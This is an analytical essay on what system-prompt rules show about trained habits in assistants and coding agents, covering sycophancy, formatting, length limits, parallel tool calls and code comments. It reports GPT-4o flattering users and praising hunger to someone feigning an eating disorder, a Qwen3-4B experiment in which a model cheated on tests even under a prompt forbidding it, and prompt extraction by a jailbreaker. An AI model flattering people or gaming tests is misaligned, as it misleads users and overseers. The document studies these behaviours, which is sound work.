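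This result alone would count against OpenAI's explanation, but the outcome also depended on what the model had learned earlier. The researchers trained some models on goblin answers without a system prompt, some with a particular prompt, and some first one way and then the other.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the particular prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
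| Under the particular prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the particular prompt alone had almost no effect on goblin mentions elsewhere. When the model had already learned to mention goblins without any system prompt, the same training raised mentions elsewhere by about 22 points. If OpenAI's models already had a slight tendency to mention goblins, or picked one up from the reused fine-tuning examples, the Nerdy reward could have strengthened it in a similar way, even in responses without the Nerdy prompt.

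The comparison is loose, though. Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with example answers that all mentioned goblins, while OpenAI's models learned it from a reward that only tended to favour them. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B under one prompt on programming problems whose tests it could cheat. After training, it cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Behaviour that a model learns from rewards can therefore carry over to other prompts, even one that explicitly forbids it.

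It is also unclear whether the habit outlasted GPT-5.5. The cleaned-up rewards and data should have helped the models that OpenAI trained next, but *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Its review ran to 1 October and included GPT-6 Astra. By then, OpenAI had published side-by-side examples of improved wording for two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but these examples don't show how often any tic occurs.

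If the goblin rule is missing from a later prompt, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had cured the habit either, because the company may only have been cutting text. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI began advising developers to write leaner prompts for GPT-5.6, after shorter ones had raised scores by 10–15% in its internal tests of coding agents.

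## What do rules on flattery, formatting and length show about assistants?

We know more about the effects of rules on flattery, formatting and length than about those of the goblin rule, because users and developers kept watching the behaviour after the rules were added. The results vary a lot. A prompt change quickly reduced flattery from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A rule in Claude Code against a stock phrase didn't stop the model from using it. Anthropic's rules against bulleted lists may have pushed list-like writing into paragraphs, and its word limits helped make three models worse at programming.

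Praise, lists and long answers are harder to judge than mentions of goblins, because people want some of them. A compliment can be deserved, and a list is often the clearest way to set out a recipe. A rule against compliments or lists suggests that the developer thought the model used too many of them.

### GPT-4o: a new prompt before an explanation

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval through answers that exploit their raters' quirks and look better without being better.

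On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The new version praised almost anything users wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with sayings that praised hunger.

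OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't published the old or new prompt, but Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had extracted them, and a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to break their rules) had copies of both. OpenAI had originally told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", but replaced this with instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

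Anyone comparing the two system prompts would have suspected the line about the user's vibe, since a model that tries to match people's mood could easily end up agreeing with them. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI seemed to confirm this when he said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since "found an antidote".

But the line was not the cause. Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had ruled it out and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. If the observers were right, earlier versions of GPT-4o had received the same instruction without flattering people this much, so something else must have changed.

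OpenAI explained the change in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This moved the blame from the prompt to training, but OpenAI didn't say what it had changed there. Willison (2025) called the post relatively thin.

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was much more specific. OpenAI uses several weighted reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

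To see how a change in weights can do this, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Training makes frank answers more likely with the first set of weights and flattering answers more likely with the second, even though each answer's scores are the same in both cases and nobody has asked for flattery.

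OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI doesn't mention retraining the model without the new signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. There is stronger evidence that training in general caused the problem, because OpenAI fixed it by going back to the earlier model.

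OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the negative impact, but it gives no figures, and its launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI also went ahead with the rollback, so it evidently didn't consider the prompt a sufficient fix.

Someone could have correctly inferred from the new rule that training had made GPT-4o sycophantic. An OpenAI employee was among those who wrongly blamed the deleted line for the sycophancy. An explanation that a developer gives within hours of an emergency fix therefore deserves less trust than one that follows an investigation.

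OpenAI also promised in its first post to refine its system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. After an incident like this, a company has good reason to keep a rule against sycophancy even for models that don't need it.

### Claude 4's ban on praising the question

Anthropic released Claude 4 about a month after the GPT-4o update. A new rule in its system prompt barred Claude from starting a response by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent "or any other positive adjective". Willison saw the rule as an attempt to restrain language models' natural sycophancy, and mentioned ChatGPT's recent trouble as an example.

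Breunig (2025) thought that OpenAI's mistake had clearly inspired the rule, and that it had happened too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same behaviour, so Anthropic put an instruction in the prompt. If this is right, the rule is weaker evidence about Claude. Anthropic may have checked Claude for the behaviour after OpenAI's mistake, or it may have added the rule as a precaution.

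The dates fit Breunig's explanation, but the wording of the rule fits it less well. People's most serious complaint about GPT-4o was that it endorsed bad ideas and encouraged harmful feelings, while Anthropic's rule only covers how a response begins. "Fascinating" and "profound" look like words that someone had noticed in Claude's answers, much as Anthropic's earlier rule against "Certainly" listed openings that Claude might use. Askell's remarks also show that Anthropic knew by November 2024 that its models gave in too easily when users corrected them. Perhaps the GPT-4o incident made Anthropic act on a habit it already knew about.

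Anthropic measured sycophancy in Claude directly a year later. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) took a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations and found that people were seeking personal guidance in roughly 6% of them. An automatic classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

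These figures show that Claude was sometimes sycophantic a year after the ban, and that how often depended heavily on the subject. Someone who tested Claude only on career questions, for example, might have concluded that there was little to worry about. The figures don't measure how often Claude 4 opened with a compliment in May 2025, because they come from much later conversations and cover a broader kind of behaviour. They also describe Claude with a system prompt in place, so the weights alone might produce more sycophancy or less.

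Anthropic hasn't published a count of complimentary openings with and without the rule, but its later prompts may show what the rule failed to cover. Anthropic kept the ban in the Claude Opus 4.1 prompt and added a longer passage telling Claude to evaluate theories and ideas critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them". Anthropic also told Claude to give honest feedback that people might not want to hear. The original Claude 4 prompt contained neither instruction.

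The addition makes sense because a model can follow the original rule and still be sycophantic. It can leave out "great question" and then agree with a hopeless business plan. But the longer passage comes just before an instruction about users who may be losing touch with reality, so Anthropic may have written it for that more dangerous situation, and not because Claude was still sycophantic after it stopped giving compliments.

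The autumn 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 contain neither the ban nor the longer passage. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving them out.

In September 2026, Anthropic added a much narrower rule, telling Claude Fable 5.1 not to tell people that self-harm works or helps them, "even when they say so themselves". Breunig hoped that this would override the model's trained tendency to please people. The quoted words describe the situation in which an overly agreeable model would give a harmful answer, though a careful developer might write such a rule without having seen a failure, given how serious the subject is.

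### "You're absolutely right"

In Claude Code, Anthropic addressed a different form of flattery by telling the model to avoid excessive praise and "over-the-top validation", such as "You're absolutely right". The model usually says this after a user has corrected it or objected to something. The chat prompt's ban on praising questions would not have covered the phrase, because it praises the user's judgement.

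Many users had noticed the behavior this rule targeted. According to nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts*, the rule "didn't work well enough, famously", and the excessive validation continued. That is a report of common experience, not a measurement. The rule might have halved how often the phrase appeared, because a user who sees it five times a day instead of ten will probably still be annoyed.

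Askell had found that naming an exact phrase helped to break a habit, so this rule's poor results are a little surprising. One possible reason is that programmers can work with a coding agent for hours, while the system prompt stays at the very beginning of the text the model receives. In the chat prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic warned that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and it arranged to send reminders. Another possibility is that training had made this habit stronger than the "Certainly" habit. Nobody has published the counts that would show which explanation is right.

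Anthropic removed the rule around the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. nilenso credited reinforcement learning with making it unnecessary. Anthropic may well have improved the training, but it removed the whole section on tone and style at the same time, so the deletion isn't specific evidence that the model had lost this habit.

### Bulleted lists, with and without bullets

Anthropic addressed lists in three places in the Claude 4 prompt. It told Claude not to use them in casual or emotional conversations, to write reports and explanations in prose, and again to avoid lists, along with Markdown, in casual conversation. If Claude used bullet points, each had to be at least one or two sentences long. Willison inferred that language models have a strong tendency to answer with lists.

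Most people who have used an assistant would agree, but neither Willison nor Anthropic gives any figures. The habit may also not be a quirk, since a developer could have deliberately rewarded lists in technical answers, and the model then used them in other conversations too, such as when comforting someone after a break-up.

The same rules appeared in prompts for later models, but Anthropic evidently copied at least one of them from prompt to prompt. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to use lists "for reports, documents, explanations, or unless the user explicitly asks", which doesn't quite make sense. The same faulty sentence was in the prompt for Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Its presence in later prompts therefore doesn't show that anyone had seen each new model overuse lists, or that training never solved the problem.

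By June 2026 Anthropic had tidied the wording but kept the rule strict. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of a documentation page that gives the prompt in English, allows lists only if the user asks for them or the content is complex enough to make them "essential for clarity". In reports and explanations, it allows bullets only if the user asks for a list or ranking.

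Breunig called Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers that "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", meaning that they pack curt points into dense paragraphs. He blamed this partly on the prompt, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

The prompt makes this explanation plausible, because Anthropic told Claude to write lists in prose, with wording like "some things include: x, y, and z" and no bullets or new lines. A model could follow that instruction by planning the same list as before and joining the items with commas, but the writing would still lack the connections between ideas that a good paragraph has.

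Opus 5 is a problem for Breunig's explanation, though. Its prompts never contained the strict rule, as a comparison of the relevant lines shows.

| Prompt | When Claude may use lists | General instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | When asked, or when essential for clarity | None |
| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | When asked, or when they help with clarity | Keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" |
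| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | When asked, or when they help with clarity, but no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats | Same as Opus 5 |
| Opus 5, 30 October 2026 | Same as in July | Same as in July, plus a preference for short, direct sentences over "compressed or clever phrasing" |

Breunig found the same style in Fable 5 and Opus 5. Only Fable 5 had the strict list rule, and only Opus 5 had a general instruction to be brief, so neither rule can explain the style in both models. Each rule might have caused it in one model, since an instruction to be brief could also produce curt, crowded paragraphs. A simpler explanation may be that training gave both models a tendency towards compressed writing, which the prompts made better or worse.

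Training could also have preserved the effect of an old list rule. Askell described how a developer can train a model on examples of the behaviour a prompt produces. If Anthropic trained Opus 5 on answers written under the strict rule, the model could have learned to avoid bullets in lists even though its own prompt allowed them. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did this.

Breunig's judgement is also one reader's opinion. He gives no sample answers and doesn't say whether he used the models in the chat app, where these prompts apply. But Anthropic's later edits suggest that he had noticed something real. In October, about eight weeks after he published his criticism, it added the line against compressed phrasing to the Opus 5 prompt. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it told Claude that it could spread an answer over several turns "rather than cram everything into one output", probably because the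 model tended to put too much into a single answer.

In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic also says it limits formatting because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal and professional, which can seem out of place when someone is being friendly or emotional. Anthropic had already told Claude never to use bullet points when declining a task, for the similar reason that the extra care of writing prose "helps soften the blow".

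These reasons change what a reader can infer. An unexplained ban on bullets suggests that the model uses too many. The explained rule is partly about manners, and Anthropic might have written it even if Claude used lists no more often than a person would. Similarly, the coding tool Cursor has a rule that the model must never use the largest size of heading, because users find it overwhelming. nilenso suspects this rule came from user feedback or product testing. If so, we can learn more from the rule about what Cursor's users dislike than about how often the model uses large headings.

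The rules on lists have the same weakness as the ban on complimentary openings. Developers write rules about things a model can easily recognise, such as an adjective or a bullet point, even if their real complaint is harder to describe. A model can then avoid the forbidden form and keep the rest of the habit. If the developer adds a rule against what remains, a reader may mistake the two rules for evidence of two unrelated quirks.

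### Word limits for Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it added an instruction to the chat prompt to keep responses focused and concise, with brief caveats. Willison noticed it two days later and took it as an attempt to make Claude less verbose. Anthropic soon confirmed that the model had a problem with length.

Anthropic confirmed this in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its investigation into complaints that Claude Code had got worse. It wrote that Opus 4.7 had a "notable behavioral quirk" compared with its predecessor, because it tended to be quite verbose. Anthropic had already mentioned this at launch.

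Anthropic uses the term slightly differently from this report, though. It said that Opus 4.7's verbosity meant more output but also made the model smarter on hard problems, so part of the habit was useful. Anthropic may not have wanted long answers for their own sake, but it did want better solutions, and training for those could have produced both.

Anthropic used several methods to shorten the output, including training and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. It also added instructions to the Claude Code system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (the points where it runs a command or edits a file) and 100 words in its final response, unless the task required more detail.

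Before releasing the length limits with Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested them internally for several weeks and saw no drop in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed them on 20 April, four days after adding them.

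A user would struggle to notice a 3% drop. A model that had solved 70 out of 100 tasks would solve 67 or 68, depending on whether Anthropic meant percentage points or a percentage of the score. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many others it ran. If it ran many, one score might have fallen by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says that the limits hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes, so they might have done less harm alone.

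The company doesn't explain how a word limit made the models worse at programming. One likely reason is that a model builds on what it has already written. Between two edits, it can write down what the last test showed and what to try next, then use those notes for the next edit. With only 25 words, it may have to leave some of that out. This would fit Anthropic's remark that verbosity helps Opus 4.7 with hard problems, and it would mean that the limits removed useful work along with the padding.

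Anthropic doesn't say how much shorter the answers became either, so we know something about the rule's side effects but not how well it worked. For GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI reported a benefit and no side effects.

Anthropic wrote the length limits to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness, but Claude Code also applied them to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who extracted the prompt from a Sonnet 4.6 session that week might have wrongly concluded that Sonnet 4.6 was too wordy. Anthropic says the limits affected the quality of Sonnet 4.6's code too, and has since told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the intended model.

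A rule in Cursor's prompt suggests that requests for brevity can also affect code. Cursor's developers tell the model to write "HIGH-VERBOSITY code", even if someone has asked it to communicate concisely. nilenso guesses that the model was treating requests for short messages as requests for short code. This is plausible, and if it's right, the rule corrects a side effect of those requests and isn't evidence of a general preference for terse code.

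No one could have identified the word limits as a cause from users' complaints. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) on 4 March, and on 26 March it had introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. It fixed both by 10 April, but each had affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback.

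OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o in much the same way. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the Claude Code prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines.

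## What do the repeated rules in coding agents show?

Anthropic could test the Claude Code prompt one line at a time because it had the models and the evaluations. Outsiders usually have only the prompts, but they can look for rules that recur across several companies' prompts. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, which Srihari Sriraman and Drew Breunig published in February 2026, compares the prompts of six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Kimi CLI and OpenHands.

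Sriraman and Breunig cleaned up extracted prompts and used Sriraman's tool to divide each one by subject, so they could see how much space each subject took. The Codex and Gemini prompts were more than twice as long as those for Claude Code and OpenHands. Over a third of Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 was about personality and steering, while Kimi's prompt, the shortest, had no guidance on workflow. Many agents assemble their prompts from snippets to suit the task, so each file represents one session. After checking the files against public examples, Sriraman and Breunig judged them representative enough.

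Sriraman and Breunig give two reasons why the prompts differ. Developers adjust for a particular model's quirks, and they want their products to feel different, for instance more talkative or more independent. Only the adjustments for quirks are evidence about training. To find them, Sriraman and Breunig looked for repeated instructions, capital letters and stern warnings, which they take as clear evidence of fighting the weights.

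Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote up a later talk in which Breunig described how developers end up fighting a model's training. A programmer writes a rule against a habit, sees the habit return, and repeats the rule in stronger words. In the coding agents' prompts, the labels on rules went from IMPORTANT to CRITICAL to MANDATORY, and one threat involved a $100 million penalty.

But Breunig also blamed the imprecision of ordinary language, since two phrasings of the same request can get different responses. A developer may restate a rule because the first version was unclear, not because the model failed to follow it. Developers may also repeat a rule because breaking it would have serious consequences. In the prompt for Claude Fable, O'Reilly counted at least seven versions of a limit on quoting from sources. A company worried about copyright might repeat that limit even if the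 model rarely broke it.

### Tool calls in parallel

A coding agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and requests a tool call, such as reading a file. The program around the model, often called the harness, runs the call and returns the result. If the model already knows which three files it needs, it can request them all in one turn, and the harness can read them at the same time.

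Developers ask insistently for parallel tool calls. In Claude Code's prompt, nilenso found the line "You can call multiple tools in a single response" seven times, an instruction to put independent calls in the same response four times, and an instruction about users who explicitly ask for parallel work twice. Cursor's prompt had a whole section on parallel calls, with one line marked CRITICAL INSTRUCTION and another MANDATORY. Kimi's short prompt had only one line about them, but it included "HIGHLY RECOMMENDED" in capitals. Google's wording for Gemini was milder.

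The engineers were probably less desperate than seven copies of the line suggest. One copy is in the general policy on tools, and the others are in the instructions for separate tools. An engineer who wants each tool's instructions to make sense alone would repeat the line even if the model already followed it, particularly if the harness doesn't always include every tool. The line also only tells the model that it can do something. Cursor's use of capitals is better evidence that engineers struggled to change a model's behavior.

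Sriraman and Breunig think the habit comes from post-training examples in which agents make one call at a time. Such examples may be easier to debug, and a delay hardly matters to someone producing training data. Sriraman also suggests that reinforcement learning environments don't run tools in parallel, or don't reward the time saved. All of this is conjecture, and Sriraman had not measured how often the agents made parallel calls, acknowledging that they might already make some, but not enough.

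Anthropic has confirmed the habit for one model. In 2025, its *Choosing a model* warned that Claude Sonnet 3.7 might be "less likely" to make parallel calls even when a developer allowed them. One suggested remedy was a "batch tool" that exists only to combine several calls into one. But the same page described the Claude 4 models as excellent at parallel calls by default, and by early 2026 Claude Code was running later models such as Claude Opus 4.5. By then, the seven lines may have encouraged something the model mostly did anyway. Some of the habit may have remained, since Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) notes that a model may still call tools one at a time on some prompts.

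A harness can also cause serial calls by itself. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that a program should return the results of parallel calls in one message. If it returns them separately, the history "teaches" Claude to avoid parallel calls for the rest of the conversation, although the weights haven't changed. A developer with this bug would see the same behaviour that the rules are meant to correct.

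Evidence from Cognition supports part of Sriraman's conjecture about rewards. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* reports that agents searching code commonly take 10 to 20 successive turns. Cognition trained its own search models to make eight calls at once and got strong results in four turns. So models can learn to work in parallel when they are trained to, as the conjecture would predict.

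Cursor rewards its own model, Composer, for working in parallel whenever possible, so the claim that training environments lack parallel calls is too broad. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by a Cursor engineer, Composer's training environment closely imitates the product, where the agent chooses between serial and parallel calls.

Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, did something similar with subagents, which are extra agents that a main agent starts to handle parts of a task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for Kimi K2.5 as a sum of three terms:

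reward = performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finishing

The two λs set the weight of the extra terms, and Moonshot lowered both as training went on. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct subagents, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, so splitting work among more subagents doesn't always help.

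Developers have good reasons to ask for parallel tool calls even when a model has no habit to correct. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 difficult web research questions and compared one tool call per turn with three.

| | One call per turn | Three calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 68% |
| Cost for 100 questions | $102.50 | $65.70 |
| Average time per question | 1,523 seconds | 904 seconds |

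Given these savings, a company might demand parallel calls even from a model that already made them half the time. Lin and colleagues also found that a reminder before every turn controlled the number of calls more reliably than an instruction in the system message. Companies may therefore repeat some rules because a single line works poorly over a long task.

### Comments in code

Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for human readers, and the computer ignores them. Most of the prompts in the study discourage comments, but in different ways.

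| Agent | Rule on comments, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Add none unless the user asks or the code is complex |
| Codex, older prompts | Remove almost all inline comments before finishing |
| Codex, newer prompts | Explain code that isn't self-explanatory, but rarely |
| Cursor | Don't comment on obvious code or narrate your actions |
| Gemini CLI | Comment sparingly, on why and not what, and never talk to the user this way |

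Sriraman's main conjecture is that models comment heavily because they learn from a lot of teaching material, such as tutorials, notebooks and programming contest solutions, which has more comments than professional code. Training that rewards long reasoning might also make models wordy in code, and perhaps nothing in the reward favours brevity. Sriraman's joint article with Breunig instead attributes the habit to the conversations programmers hold in the comments of public code. Neither article tests these causes against each other.

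Sriraman and Breunig observed that Opus 4.5 reasoned in code comments when they switched off its thinking (the reasoning it writes before it answers). They don't say how often this happened, but it better supports the idea that the model uses comments to work through problems than the idea that it imitates tutorials. Google's ban on talking to the user through comments may have a similar origin. nilenso wonders whether the developers saw a model reasoning in its comments and mistook this for messages to the user.

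If so, several different behaviours may have prompted the rules. A comment that a model writes to work out the next line is useful, but OpenAI's example of a bad comment, "Assigns the value to the variable", is not. Banning both kinds of comment could remove some reasoning along with the clutter, as Anthropic's word limits may have done.

Not every company still neglects brevity in its rewards. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with rewards for brevity and elegance as well as success. Comparing how often Composer commented before and after that change would be a good test of Sriraman's explanation, but Cursor hasn't published a comparison.

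### What agreement between companies is worth

A rule in one prompt may come from one engineer's irritation or one bug in a harness. If several companies with different models and tools arrive at the same rule independently, it is much less likely that each had a separate reason. It becomes more likely that their models share a habit and that the habit has a common source. Sriraman and Breunig reason this way when they infer shared patterns in the companies' training data.

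The argument assumes that the companies arrived at the rule separately, but the wording of the parallel-call rules casts doubt on that. In its documentation, Anthropic gives developers a ready-made instruction to invoke "all relevant tools" at once, which begins "For maximum efficiency, whenever you perform multiple independent operations". Cursor's critical instruction is the same sentence with a few words changed. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a third text.

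OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* advises developers to start from the company's standard prompt and add to it. That prompt contains both the rule on comments and a long passage telling the model to read files in parallel. Another coding agent, opencode, has a prompt made in much the same way. The file in opencode's *update codex prompt* introduces the agent as "a terminal-based coding assistant", which is how OpenAI introduced Codex, with only the name changed. The opencode prompt therefore shouldn't be counted as evidence independent of OpenAI's.

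Some of the six products also run related models. The Cursor prompt in the study was for GPT-5, and Codex runs models from the same family. Agreement between those two prompts is good evidence about OpenAI's models but adds little support for a claim about models in general.

Repeated rules may also reflect programmers' shared taste, especially rules about comments. Many programmers learn that good code should need few comments. Cursor's prompt includes a rule, citing the well-known programming style book *Clean Code*, that names should be so descriptive that comments are "generally not needed". A developer could take such a rule from a style guide without ever having seen the model break it.

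Even so, copying and taste can't explain all of the agreement. The companies differ on some rules. OpenAI tells Codex not to add tests to a project that has none, while Google tells Gemini to add tests along with new features. The rules on comments are also worded differently and target different things, such as narration, obvious remarks and messages to the user. That looks more like several teams meeting related problems than like teams copying one text. The case for a widespread habit is therefore stronger for comments than for serial calls, where the rules share more wording, although Anthropic's statement about Sonnet 3.7 confirms the habit in that model.

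### Misspelled tools, saved files and guessed addresses

nilenso also tried to explain rules that appear in only one or two prompts, and described the results as unproven thought exercises. Three of them show how much the evidence can vary.

Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. The model writes which lines to remove and add, and the tool makes the change. OpenAI tells the model never to try `applypatch` or `apply-patch`. nilenso doubts these are simple slips, because models rarely misspell a tool's name when the correct one is in the prompt, and other tools have no such rule. The article suggests the tool had these names during reinforcement learning and the model learned them then.

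The model did sometimes misspell the tool's name. In a note on a change to Codex in August 2025, OpenAI called `applypatch` a "sometimes misspelling", and Codex accepts it as if it were correct. But the model could have picked up the hyphenated spelling, `apply-patch`, from text it was shown. The Codex prompt of April 2025, OpenAI's *prompt.md* (2025), had no ban yet and used that spelling in the heading above its instructions for the tool. The tool's help message uses it too. Neither text contains `applypatch`, so the theory of older names could still explain that spelling.

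Another possible cause is a training harness that accepts malformed tool calls. *Better Models* (2026), by the programmer Armin Ronacher, reports that newer Claude models added invented fields to calls in Pi, an open-source coding agent. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Claude Opus 4.8 did this around 20% of the time. He hypothesizes that Anthropic trained the models in something like Claude Code, which silently repairs malformed calls, so mistakes could still earn a reward. If OpenAI's training harness accepted `applypatch`, training would have done little to discourage its use. This is a guess, and the Codex models Ronacher tested did not invent fields.

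A related rule in Cursor tells the model that the terminal has no ApplyPatch command. There is stronger evidence of a trained habit here. *Patch-22* is a small program for people whose models keep calling `apply_patch` as a terminal command in agents where no such command exists. Those agents don't use Codex's harness, so the models' habit probably comes from their training. OpenAI also confirms that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex on the `apply_patch` format.

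Developers handle some faults of this kind by changing the program instead of adding a rule, so the prompt doesn't reveal them. For example, the model sometimes wrote a patch without calling the tool, and OpenAI changed the program so that it would not try to run the patch as a command.

**Telling users to save the file.** OpenAI instructs Codex not to tell users to "save the file" or "copy the code into a file" after it has changed the file. nilenso thinks the model is behaving as it would in ChatGPT, where users have to copy code out of the conversation. This is plausible. The rule was in the April 2025 prompt, before GPT-5, and a shorter version was still in OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex.

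The model may simply have lacked information, though. In the April prompt, OpenAI described a session running in a container (an isolated environment) and did not say that the user could see the files there, so advice to copy the code would have been reasonable. In a later version, OpenAI stated that the user works on the same computer and presented the rule as a consequence. nilenso takes the absence of such a rule for the other agents as a sign that the habit belongs to GPT models, but Cursor's prompt was also for a GPT model, so a deeply trained habit should have caused trouble there too.

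**Guessing web addresses.** Near the top of Claude Code's prompt, Anthropic tells the model never to generate or guess URLs unless it is confident that they are "for helping the user with programming". Because the rule appears so early and uses capitals, nilenso suspects that the model has a strong learned tendency to invent links, perhaps because answers with links seem more credible. Safety is another obvious motive, but nilenso thinks it less likely because the prompt deals with other risks elsewhere.

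The exception favours the safety explanation. Anthropic asks the model to be confident about an address's purpose, which seems more like a limit on what people may use the tool for. A developer worried about invented links would want the model to be confident that the address exists. Claude may well invent links, as many language models have, but this rule is poor evidence that it does. Of the three readings, this one has the least support, even though the rule has the most prominent place in its prompt.

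### Running Claude with Codex's prompt

Sriraman and Breunig also tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness on programming tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, using either Anthropic's prompt or OpenAI's prompt for Codex. The weights and the harness were the same, so a consistent difference between the two setups should come from the prompt.

Sriraman and Breunig found that the two versions behaved differently from the start. With the Codex prompt, Opus 4.5 read the documentation first, worked out the problem and then wrote the solution once. With Anthropic's prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. The pattern held over many tasks. Changing the prompt was enough to replace the trial and error, but someone who had watched Opus 4.5 only in Claude Code could easily have mistaken it for a trained habit.

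Both versions solved every task in the sample, so the experiment shows an effect on how the model works but not on its success rate. It can't support the article's claim that the prompt determines whether a model reaches its full potential. Because the experiment replaced the entire prompt, we also can't tell which instructions mattered. The article doesn't report how many tasks were used or how often each was repeated. It also doesn't report whether parallel calls or comments changed, which would have connected the experiment to the rules it had been studying.

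The harness can affect success. Course slides from UT Austin (2026) cite a test in which developers raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 without changing the model. They rewrote the prompt, but they also gave the model a map of its environment and detected when it repeated commands, so the new prompt accounts for only part of the gain.

The same difficulty arises with how independently agents work. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) starts from the common impression that Codex needs less supervision than Claude Code. OpenAI tells GPT-5.2 to keep going until it has completely resolved the task, whereas Anthropic gives Claude a tool for asking the user questions and encourages Claude to use it. These instructions alone could explain the difference in behaviour.

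nilenso suspects that OpenAI has trained the behaviour into its Codex models too, because the prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex is half as long as the one for GPT-5.2 and leaves out the sections on autonomy. But in its guide to the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lists instructions on autonomy and persistence among the most critical parts of a prompt and prints them in full. Even if the training had worked, OpenAI still wanted developers to ask for the behaviour in words.

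## What else can lead a developer to write a rule?

A developer may write a rule because of a lawsuit, customers' tastes, a stray word elsewhere in the prompt, or a harm that nobody has yet seen the model cause. Such a rule can look exactly like one that corrects a trained habit. Telling them apart usually takes evidence from outside the rule, such as court dates or test results.

### Lawsuits over song lyrics

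On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a long new rule on copyright. Willison compared the prompts and found that Anthropic had told Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, "in whole or in part". The ban covers choruses, last lines, melodies written out note by note, and song lines that a user enters one at a time while claiming to have written them. Once Claude has refused a request, it must also refuse narrower or rephrased versions for the rest of the conversation.

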